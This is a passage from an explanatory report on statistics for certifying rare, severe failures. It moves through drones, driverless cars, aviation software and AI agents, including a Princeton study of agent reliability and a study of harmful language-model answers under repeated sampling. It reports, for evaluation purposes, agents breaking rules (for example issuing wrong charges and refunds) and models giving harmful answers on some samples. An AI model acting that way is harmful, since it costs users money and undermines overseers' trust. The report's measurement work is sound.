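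These estimates depend on the part of the curve beyond the largest recorded war. When Cirillo and Taleb raised the cap to 9 billion people, the mean for conflicts above 145,000 casualties rose to 40.4 million. They also randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, and repeated this 100,000 times. In more than 99% of the samples, the tail was still so heavy that the mean would be infinite without a cap. This is good evidence that the heavy tail isn't caused by gaps in the historical record, but weaker evidence that the curve has the right shape where there are no data.

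Cirillo and Taleb point out that an average taken above a cut-off corresponds to what risk managers call expected shortfall. In certification, then, even a statistic designed to describe the tail can come out too low, for the same reason as the plain mean. The size of the largest possible loss also matters. A robot vacuum cleaner can do only so much damage, so a few thousand runs may give a fair picture of its average loss. An agent with write access to a company's main database could do far more harm than any failure in its test records.

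*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) applies the argument to AI safety. Navaie considers average performance the wrong thing to report if losses have a long tail, and he finds the 0.1% of cases that failed more informative than a 99.9% benchmark score. The paper argues for a standard of evidence but does not measure how heavy the tail of AI losses is, and the war data cannot show this either.

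### The Princeton reliability study

The most complete attempt so far to measure more than the success rates of AI agents is a Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The benchmarks were GAIA, which has 165 tasks, and τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated airline customers. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because another group had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times, with settings chosen to keep randomness low.

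They measured twelve properties in four groups.

| Dimension | Metrics | How the study measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Compared the five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, rephrased instructions | Divided accuracy under each disturbance by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task and compared the answer with the result |
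| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | Had another model, GPT-4o, judge the record of what the agent did |

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so an agent that reports 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the agent gives higher confidence to the tasks it succeeds at than to those it fails. The Brier score combines the two and is based on the average squared gap between confidence and result.

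The outcome consistency score is

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of the five runs of task t that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1. Agent A from the earlier example, which always solves the same 60 tasks, would score 1, and agent B, with a 60% chance on every task, would score 0.04 given unlimited runs. Five runs flatter an erratic agent, however. An agent that tossed a coin on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five coin tosses cannot split evenly.

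Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Progress was moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with tool errors and altered data formats. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning affected them more, particularly on GAIA, where several models' accuracy dropped sharply.

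The confidence results also show how an average can hide individual failures. Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models, so newer agents are better at estimating how often they succeed overall. Discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks are likely to fail, did not improve noticeably on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks can therefore report 80% confidence on every task, which is accurate overall but doesn't help its user predict which ones will fail.

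Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations. But each model had only 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks. Even if none of those runs contained a severe violation, the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe violations would be about 2.3%, and repeated runs of the same task give less information than that calculation assumes.

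The main finding on reliability rests on two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and on a choice of metrics that Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. A review of an earlier version, posted on the open preprint review site PREreview, criticised the paper for giving the dimensions equal weight, relying on the agents' own reports of confidence, and using a language model of unknown reliability to judge harm. The last objection is the most relevant to severe failures, because the count of them is only accurate if the judge recognises them.

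Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan listed their own doubts in *New Paper*, a blog post about that earlier version, which covered 14 models. They don't expect agents to be fully reliable in three years, as they would be if the trend continued in a straight line, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before.

### Testing the safety score

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so gains elsewhere cannot offset any decline in it. If safety were instead a fourth equal part of the average, and an agent went from no violations to severe harm on 1% of its tasks, its safety score would fall from 1 to 0.99 and its overall score by only 0.0025. An improvement of 0.01 in consistency would cancel the loss.

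The separate safety score, as the first section mentioned, still partly merges severity classes. It is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. An agent with high-severity violations on 1% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent with low-severity violations on 4%. The study credits this formula to Kaplan and Garrick, whose paper rejects probability times consequence as a definition of risk for exactly this reason.

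The two components of the score separate these agents. The first has a compliance score of 0.99 and a harm score of 0, and the second has 0.96 and 0.75 (a higher harm score means milder violations). But the harm score can mislead on its own. If the first agent also committed low-severity violations on another 4% of tasks, its average violation would be milder and its harm score would rise from 0 to 0.6, even though the agent would be strictly worse.

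The weights also depend on how the study converts the judge's ratings. The judge rates errors from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe exposed personal data and security problems as high severity, with scores of 6 to 8. The study then converts those scores to medium severity, with a weight of 0.5. Two leaks of customers' personal data therefore count the same as one deleted database. No choice of weights would suit every buyer, which is another reason to ask for the breakdown by severity class.

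### When a summary is enough

Summary statistics remain in use partly because they are stable. If two versions of a system fail on 10% and 9% of tasks, testing each on 10,000 tasks will usually show which is better. For a disaster that happens once in 10,000 tasks, detecting the same proportional improvement just as reliably would take about 11 million tasks for each version. A team that changes its product every week cannot wait for that, but it can at least use the success rate to see quickly whether ordinary performance has dropped.

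Average scores are also easier to compare and need fewer benchmark runs. Two buyers who run the same fixed benchmark can compare their results directly, while a reliability profile depends on many choices about what to disturb and how to weigh it. The earlier version of the Princeton study took 500 benchmark runs, whereas running each benchmark once for each of its 14 models would have taken 28. Its researchers want developers to publish reliability profiles alongside accuracy.

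Averages are most defensible when failures are small, similar and recoverable. If a coding assistant's bad suggestions each take a programmer about a minute to reject, the average number per day is nearly all the employer needs to estimate the lost time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers have widely adopted such assistants despite their uneven reliability, because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues would accept an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest as an assistant, but perhaps not as an autonomous system. Review works only if someone notices the error while the action can still be reversed. Even an excellent reviewer will be too late if the agent sends a payment before anyone looks at it.

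A poor average can also be enough to reject a system without studying its rare severe failures. If a hospital cannot use a summariser that makes errors in more than 5% of its summaries, it can reject one that makes errors in 30% without working out how many of those errors would have harmed a patient.

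## Counting failures in ordinary testing

Before accepting a system, a certifier needs to know how high its severe failure rate could be. The most direct method is to run the system many times in ordinary use and count the failures. This works well for failures that happen once in a hundred trials but is impractical for those that happen once in a billion.

### The rule of three

Suppose an assessor runs a system n times and sees no severe failure. If the true chance of a severe failure is p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

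(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. The assessor therefore solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and gets p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten clean drone landings this comes to 26%, the figure in the first section.

For longer tests, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. In very short tests the rule gives too high a bound (30% instead of 26% for the ten landings), so it errs on the safe side.

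If the system does fail, the bound is the value of p at which the test would produce that many failures or fewer only 5% of the time. For one failure the equation is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

The first term is the chance of no failures. The second is the chance of exactly one, which could happen on any of the n trials. The solution is the exact binomial bound. When trials are many and failures rare, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answer and depends only on the expected number of failures, m = np. For k failures, the assessor solves

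e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!) = 0.05.

The solution is 3.0 for no failures, 4.7 for one and 6.3 for two, and dividing it by n gives the bound. The invented hospital summariser, with 2 severe errors in 10,000 summaries, therefore has a bound of 6.3 per 10,000, about three times its observed rate. After 20 failures the bound would be 29/n, only 45% above the observed rate, because the estimate becomes more precise as the assessor sees more failures. A very reliable system produces few failures, so its reliability is hard to measure.

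The table gives the number of trials an assessor needs to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below a given level.

| Rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

At one trial a minute, 299 trials take about five hours, 29,956 take three weeks, and 3 billion take 5,700 years. Even 299 is more than the 228 tasks in METR's whole collection. For 99% confidence, the assessor replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 4.6.

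### RAND's mileage calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the equivalent distances were 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

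Showing that the cars are safer than people takes much longer. Suppose that their true death rate λ is 20% below the human rate H. They will have some deaths, and after x deaths the upper bound on the expected number is roughly x + 1.645√x by the normal approximation. For the cars to pass, that bound has to be below the number of deaths that human drivers would cause over the same distance. The distance at which this happens is

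n = λ · (1.645 / (H − λ))²,

or 4.97 billion miles. Over that distance the cars would be expected to cause about 43 deaths and human drivers about 54.

The count could easily exceed 43 by chance, so cars that really were 20% safer would pass only about half the time. Kalra and Paddock raise the distance to 11 billion miles to give these cars an 80% chance of passing. Cars that are 5% safer would need 215 billion miles for the same chance.

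*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and the companies Mobileye and Volvo all relied on the normal curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is correct for small counts. After three deaths, the normal formula gives a bound of 5.8/n, while the exact Poisson bound is 7.8/n. But an exact bound after 43 deaths would raise the 5 billion miles only to about 5.1 billion, and the 275 million miles already come from the exact binomial formula.

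The death rate that RAND used is close to the current one. NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. At the 2025 rate, the two distances become 272 million and 4.9 billion miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but first quarters run low. In 2015, the first-quarter rate was 1.03 and the full-year rate was 1.15, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*. The National Safety Council, a charity whose counts run higher, puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.12 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. The rate was 1.73 in 1994, and Kalra and Paddock warn that the human rate may keep changing. If it falls, autonomous cars have to drive further to show that they match it.

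In December 2025 the software researcher Derek Jones criticized RAND's assumption of a hundred-car fleet, calling one of its results, 400 years to measure the death rate to within 20%, "just silly". He noted that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the same 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replied that RAND was asking whether to allow mass use at all. A regulator that let 100,000 cars drive for 14 years to collect the data would already have allowed mass use. Chambers (2025) reproduces the exchange, from a mailing list for safety engineers, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

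### One failure in a billion hours

Software researchers reached a similar conclusion about aircraft long before RAND. The aviation limit for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion flight hours. Showing at 95% confidence that a system meets it would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running continuously. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could avoid such lengthy testing. They also considered running several separately written programs that check each other. The combined failure rate would be tiny if the programs failed independently, but no practical test could confirm their independence at such low rates.

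Littlewood and Strigini, also in 1993, approached the problem through Bayesian inference. In this method, an assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and uses the test results to update it. They asked how much a test should change the assessor's mind. Suppose an assessor begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees k clean trials. The probability that the next m trials will also be clean is

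(k + 1) / (k + m + 1).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, counting each hour as a trial, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is only about 50%, and the assessor can be 99% sure of only the next ten. As Strigini summarised the argument in the exchange that Chambers reproduces, the limited flying before certification adds almost nothing to what someone could claim before it. If a maker flies an airplane for 3,000 hours without a catastrophic failure, the upper bound on the rate of such failures is one per 1,000 hours, a million times the allowed rate.

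Defenders of aviation practice reply that testing was never meant to be the only evidence of safety. Engineers also analyse how each component can fail, add backups so that no single failure is catastrophic, and follow strict rules when they write and check software. Almost all the support for the safety claim has to come from this design evidence. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that it could not support a claim of one accident in a billion hours either.

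Airliners have since built up a good record, which is evidence that certification usually works. Strigini replies that the low accident rates are known only afterwards. When the FAA certifies a new type, it has to judge whether this one will also be safe or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers find the flaw. The FAA can estimate the odds for a typical new type from the industry's record, but it can't identify the exceptions that way. Those odds can still serve as a prior, as they do in a more careful version of Littlewood and Strigini's method.

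### Conservative Bayesian inference

Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, a curve that gives a probability for every range of failure rates. Few assessors know enough to specify one, and many choose a standard curve for convenience. When a test produces few or no failures, the shape of that curve can largely determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then finds the curve consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence in the system.

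Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's question. They needed three inputs:

- an engineering goal ε, which they set at a hundredth of the human death rate;
- the assessor's confidence θ, before road testing, that the car meets this goal;
- a lowest possible death rate, which they set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile because a tyre or engine can fail however good the software is.

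The assessor wants to be 95% sure that the death rate is below a limit p, here the human rate.

When the car has had no deaths, the least favourable prior puts all the probability on two points. The share θ goes on ε itself, the worst rate that still meets the goal, because a clean record counts least in its favour. The rest goes just above p, because of all the unacceptable rates this one is the most likely to produce a clean record by luck. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence after n clean miles:

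confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

| Method | Death-free miles needed to match human drivers |
|---|---|
| RAND, no prior belief | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 10% | 476 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 50% | 273 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 90% | 69 million |
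| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues published the results for 10% and 90%, and the formula gives the other two. An assessor who is already 95% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a person needs no road test to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe. The reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million therefore comes entirely from the assessor's earlier belief, and a regulator should ask for the evidence behind it. Driving without failures, however far, cannot support a limit below ε, because the stated beliefs do not justify a lower one.

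The two 95% figures also mean different things. RAND's figure describes the test procedure, as the drone's bound in the first section does, while the Bayesian figure is the assessor's probability, after the test, that this car is within the limit.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from a separate safety system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Such a system can be simple enough to work without machine learning, so engineers can verify it by established methods. The assessor would start from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults, and could add evidence from simulation. But they say more research is needed on how to justify beliefs strong enough for driverless cars.

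The conservative method requires many more miles after a death. For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and one death so far, it requires 3.9 billion miles with θ = 90%, while the exact Poisson bound requires 1.15 billion. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% on the lowest possible rate, 10⁻¹⁵, because a car with that rate would hardly ever have had a death, so the death is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the car is good. The required distance therefore depends on the lowest possible rate, which hardly mattered before the death. If that rate were 10⁻¹² instead, the method would require 2.2 billion miles. An assessor who uses the method after a failure should try several values for the lowest possible rate and publish the results.

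With 43 deaths and a limit of 8.72 deaths per billion miles, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues compare this with RAND's 4.97 billion, but RAND's figure is for the weaker claim that the rate is below the human rate of 10.9 per billion. Under the exact Poisson bound, the stricter limit requires about 6.4 billion miles, so the conservative method requires about 12 times as many miles for the same claim.

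The least favourable prior also depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is below a limit differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using either in place of the other makes the system look safer than the evidence supports.

### Related tests

The calculations so far treat trials as independent. An assessor might test an AI agent on 30 tasks, ten times each, and see no failures in 300 runs. If the agent does the same thing every time it meets a task, those runs count as only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 10% (3/30) rather than 1% (3/300). Cars in one fleet are not independent either, because they share software and a single flaw can affect all of them on the same day.

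Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated how much dependence between tests can weaken the evidence from testing. Their example is a protection system for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, with a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands (a demand is an occasion when the plant needs the system to act). If the tests are independent, an assessor needs about 46,000 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that the system meets the target. In their model of dependent tests, a failure makes another failure on the next demand more likely. In the extreme case, every demand has the same result as the first, so a system that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 demands has an almost 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

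*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who gives a 5% chance that the tests are positively related rather than independent. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's conservative confidence in the system first rises, then levels off, and finally falls towards zero. It falls because a very long clean run is easier to explain by tests that keep repeating the same easy case, or a checker that misses failures, than by a mediocre system being lucky thousands of times. The paper describes further testing as potentially futile when the other evidence is weak.

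The fall is a worst case that depends on allowing for extremely strong relationships between tests. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the problem is much smaller if the assessor also gives some probability to the software having no faults. They expect the assessor to investigate whether something other than reliability explains the clean record. The assessor could plant known failures to see whether the checker catches them, or draw tests from more varied sources, but running more of the same tests would not help.

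### Missing conditions

After a colleague calculated from RAND's graph that a fleet could show it matched the human crash rate in about a million miles, the software safety expert Martyn Thomas (2016) wrote in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the cars have to drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. Suppose a driverless taxi completes 30,000 trips without a severe failure, 300 of them in snow. The upper bound on its failure rate is one in 10,000 for all trips, but one in 100 for trips in snow. If the taxi then enters service in a city where a tenth of trips are in snow, failures in snow alone could reach one in 1,000 of all trips, ten times the overall bound. A test with no trips in snow would have given no upper bound for snow.

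The human benchmark also depends on which travel it covers. RAND's rate included motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and increase the number of test miles a driverless car needs. Kalra and Paddock included them because driverless cars could one day replace all kinds of travel, and because their calculation was for a car that can drive anywhere a person can. A driverless taxi that operates only in a few warm cities needs a benchmark from those cities. Test engineers can fill some gaps in road testing with simulated or staged situations, but then have to work out how often each situation happens on the road.

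### Software updates

The miles or trials used to calculate a bound must also come from the system that will go into use. At the pace RAND assumed, a hundred cars would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, and no developer would go that long without updating the software to fix a known fault. Chambers says that any change to a line of code or a neural network parameter invalidates a safety claim based on past operation. He cites the worldwide outage at the internet company Cloudflare in July 2019, which followed a small change to a security rule. The outage shows that a small change can have a huge effect, but not how often this happens. If every change made past evidence worthless, nobody could use past operation to support a safety claim about a regularly updated system.

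The conservative Bayesian method gives a less absolute answer. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to be 95% sure that it matches human drivers given a prior confidence of 90%. If the developer then updates the software, the distance the new version has to drive depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles needed |
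|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version still needs more than a quarter of the original mileage. If he is only 80% confident, it needs more driving than the old version did, despite the old version's clean record. This is because he had 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse. If he could justify 90% confidence that the new version meets the goal, he could start again and need only 69 million miles. The same calculation applies to a car that moves to a new city, where the doubt is about whether the roads are harder.

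The update may also be a repair. After a failure, developers commonly fix the fault, discard the old results and restart the test. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, revisit Littlewood and Wright's argument that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. In their example, an assessor wants to be about 99% sure that software will handle the next 46 demands correctly. If he starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, he needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. If the software fails on demand 2,000, a restarted test would need another 4,602. Keeping the failure in the record raises the total to 9,229, so the software would have to handle another 7,229 correctly.

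They also ran the calculation with a conservative prior that agrees with the "equally likely" assumption on only three broad ranges of failure rates. With one choice of ranges, it required 46,861 demands if none failed and 52,320 if one did. With no failures, that is roughly ten times as many as the standard prior requires, because the standard prior assumes a smooth shape within each range, for which the assessor has no evidence.

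Keeping the failure in the record can still understate the risk, because a repair can introduce a new fault and make the system worse. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that if a car company redesigns its system after a death, the earlier data on deaths may no longer describe the car it is selling.

Zhao and colleagues warn that an individual update can make a system worse even if the system improves on average. Developers sometimes cite a falling failure rate across versions as evidence that the next one will be better still, but a forecast based on that trend will not reflect a worse update until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overall failure rate might stay roughly constant if an unchanging safety system, separate from the learned driving software, prevents most accidents.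 This is only an approximation, since each new version of the driving software can make different mistakes, including some that the safety system does not catch.

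## Finding rare failures with targeted sampling

Most ordinary tests cover cases that the system handles well. Engineers who know which conditions cause trouble can test those conditions far more often than users meet them, then weight the results to correct for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It can cut the number of tests needed by a factor of thousands, but only for the kinds of failure that the tests trigger.

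### How importance sampling works

The first section wrote the probability of a dangerous failure as Σ P(x) · F(x), where P(x) is the share of use that case x makes up and F(x) is 1 if the system fails dangerously on it. In ordinary testing, the assessor draws cases in the proportions P(x) and works out the share that fail. In importance sampling, the assessor draws them in other proportions, Q(x), and multiplies each failure by the weight P(x)/Q(x). After n tests,

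estimate = (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] · F(xᵢ).

If a condition is 100 times as common in the tests as in ordinary use, each failure in it counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test approaches the true rate. Each test draws case x with probability Q(x), so on average x adds Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · F(x) to the estimate. This simplifies to P(x) · F(x), which is the contribution of x to the true rate. The result holds as long as Q(x) is above zero wherever the system can fail.

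Suppose the delivery drone's landing pad is under water once in 10,000 landings, and the drone then misses by more than 10 metres half the time. If it has no other severe failures, its severe failure rate is 5 in 100,000. The operator makes 1,000 test landings, 500 on a pad that engineers have flooded and 500 drawn at random from ordinary deliveries. The weight for a flooded landing is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 landings fail, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is 5 in 100,000. Its relative error (the typical chance error as a share of the true rate) is about 5.5%. Ordinary testing would need about 6.7 million landings to be as precise.

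Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of such an estimate into two parts:

(relative error)² = (1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

r is the share of tests that fail, and D measures how unevenly the test mix favours different failures. D is calculated by dividing each failure's share of the failures in real use by its share of the failures in testing, subtracting 1, squaring the result and averaging over the failures in testing. It is zero if the mix makes every failure more common by the same factor. In the drone test r is a quarter and D is zero, so the squared error is 3/1,000. The ideal mix would contain only failures, in their natural proportions, and a single test would then give the exact rate, but building that mix requires already knowing that rate.

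The error grows sharply when the test mix does not target some of the failures. Suppose that unanticipated radio interference also makes the drone miss on one landing in 10,000, which raises the true rate to 15 in 100,000. In about 95% of such tests, none of the 500 ordinary landings meets interference, and the estimate stays near 5 in 100,000, a third of the true rate. In most of the other 5%, a single interference failure appears with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 205 in 100,000, almost 14 times the true rate. The estimate is still unbiased, but D has risen from 0 to about 2,200 and the relative error from 5.5% to about 300%.

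The assessor usually cannot see this in the results. A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², computed from the weights w of the failures. It is 250 when all 250 failures have equal weight, and it drops to about 1 if the test finds an interference failure. In the 95% of tests that find none, it stays at 250 and the assessor reports an error of 5.5%. Yang and colleagues warn that an assessor cannot use observed weights to certify that a test has covered the failures it did not observe.

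If a share a of the tests comes from ordinary landings, then Q(x) is at least a · P(x), and no weight can exceed 1/a. At worst, the whole test is then about as informative as its ordinary part alone. The number of ordinary landings also limits what the operator can claim about unknown dangers. By the rule of three, 500 clean ordinary landings put an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate outside the flooded pads, which is 120 times the estimated rate. To bring that bound down to 5 in 100,000, the operator would need 60,000 clean ordinary landings. Targeted testing greatly reduces the number of tests needed to measure a danger that engineers already know about, but not the number needed to rule out unknown ones.

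### Splitting

Importance sampling depends on someone choosing the test mix in advance. Splitting methods adjust it during the test by copying the runs that come closest to failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe the standard version, which breaks a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. Let s be a score for how close a run came to failure, and let L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₖ be rising levels of that score, with failure at Lₖ. Then

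P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ Lₖ | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

An assessor might simulate 1,000 drives and score each by how close the car came to hitting something. She keeps the closest 100, makes ten copies of each, and restarts the copies from the moment when the original came that close, with fresh chance events such as other drivers' choices. She then keeps the closest 100 of the new drives and repeats the process. If a tenth of the drives get through each round, and those that get through the sixth are collisions, the estimated collision rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million drives. If the runs in each round were independent, these 6,000 drives would give a relative error of about 23%. Ordinary simulation would need about 18.5 million drives to match that. The real error is larger, because copies of one drive share a history.

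The gain also depends on how well the score tracks progress towards failure. Collisions usually follow a shrinking gap, which a simulator can measure. Yang and colleagues point out that for an AI agent that might delete important data, the failure is easy to define but no natural score measures progress towards it. If the score doesn't help predict what will happen next, the assessor discards and copies runs more or less at random, and the result can be worse than ordinary sampling.

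### Scenario tests and simulation for vehicles and robots

Developers of driverless cars favour a form of targeted testing called scenario-based testing. A logical scenario describes a situation using ranges of values, such as a car cutting in 5 to 30 metres ahead at 50 to 120 kilometres an hour, and a concrete scenario fixes the values for one test. Developers run these tests in simulation or on a closed track instead of waiting for the situations to happen on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares this with mile-based testing, in which the car meets scenarios as often as it would in ordinary driving.

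Current practice can leave several questions open, including when to stop testing and how much risk remains afterwards. A developer can test every scenario on a list and still not know the failure rate, because the list does not record how often each scenario occurs. Suppose that a car fails 1% of simulated cut-ins and 20% of simulated encounters with a load that has fallen off a lorry. If cut-ins make up one driving situation in 100 and fallen loads one in 100,000, cut-ins cause 50 times as many failures, even though the car is 20 times less likely to fail in each one. With 1,000 tests of each, the pooled failure rate is 10.5%, which does not match the failure rate on any real road. Weighting the two results by frequency gives about 1 failure in 10,000 situations, and any error in the frequencies carries over into that figure.

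Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither scenario tests nor mile-based testing is always better. Scenario tests find more faults if failures cluster in the situations the developer has chosen, but those faults may rarely cause trouble in use, like many of the IBM faults in the first section. Mile-based testing finds the common faults first. Zhao and colleagues mapped both approaches onto older research on software testing and built proof-of-concept models, so their work shows what can happen but does not measure how often either approach is better in practice. They consider mile-based testing more natural for the approval decision, which depends on the risk in ordinary use. Scenario tests can support the same decision if the developer accounts for how often each scenario occurs and how often the conditions within it occur.

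Simulation adds its own error. Fidelity usually means how closely simulated data resemble the real world, but a simulator can produce realistic images and still give the wrong failure rate. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called Risk Estimation Fidelity, which concerns how well the outcomes of synthetic tests agree with those of real ones. For example, if simulated water reflects too little light, the simulated drone might miss a flooded pad 30% of the time instead of 50%. The estimated failure rate would then be 3 in 100,000 instead of 5, and a million more simulated landings would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

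A small number of targeted real-world tests can expose such an error. A hundred landings on a real flooded pad would be enough to estimate the miss rate to within about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to reject the simulator's 30%. Comparing simulated and real landings on dry pads would not reveal the error, because the drone succeeds in both cases.

### Harmful answers from language models

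A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a set of probabilities, so the same question can get a safe answer on one try and a harmful one on the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testing with a single answer misses. They put 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five models, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. For each query, they collected one answer in which the model always picked its most probable next token, and 10,000 random answers. Another language model judged the answers.

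| Model | Queries with a harmful answer on one try | Queries with at least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of tries also affected the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per query, and less safe after about 1,000.

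The last column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because one harmful answer in 10,000 is enough to count a query. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of queries would appear in that column even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The judge's error rate on Olmo-3-7B's answers must have been lower than that. If false alarms were spread evenly over the queries, a rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have produced more than the 17.9% that the judge flagged. But the judge may make more mistakes on other models' answers, and Angell and colleagues list its errors among the limits of their work.

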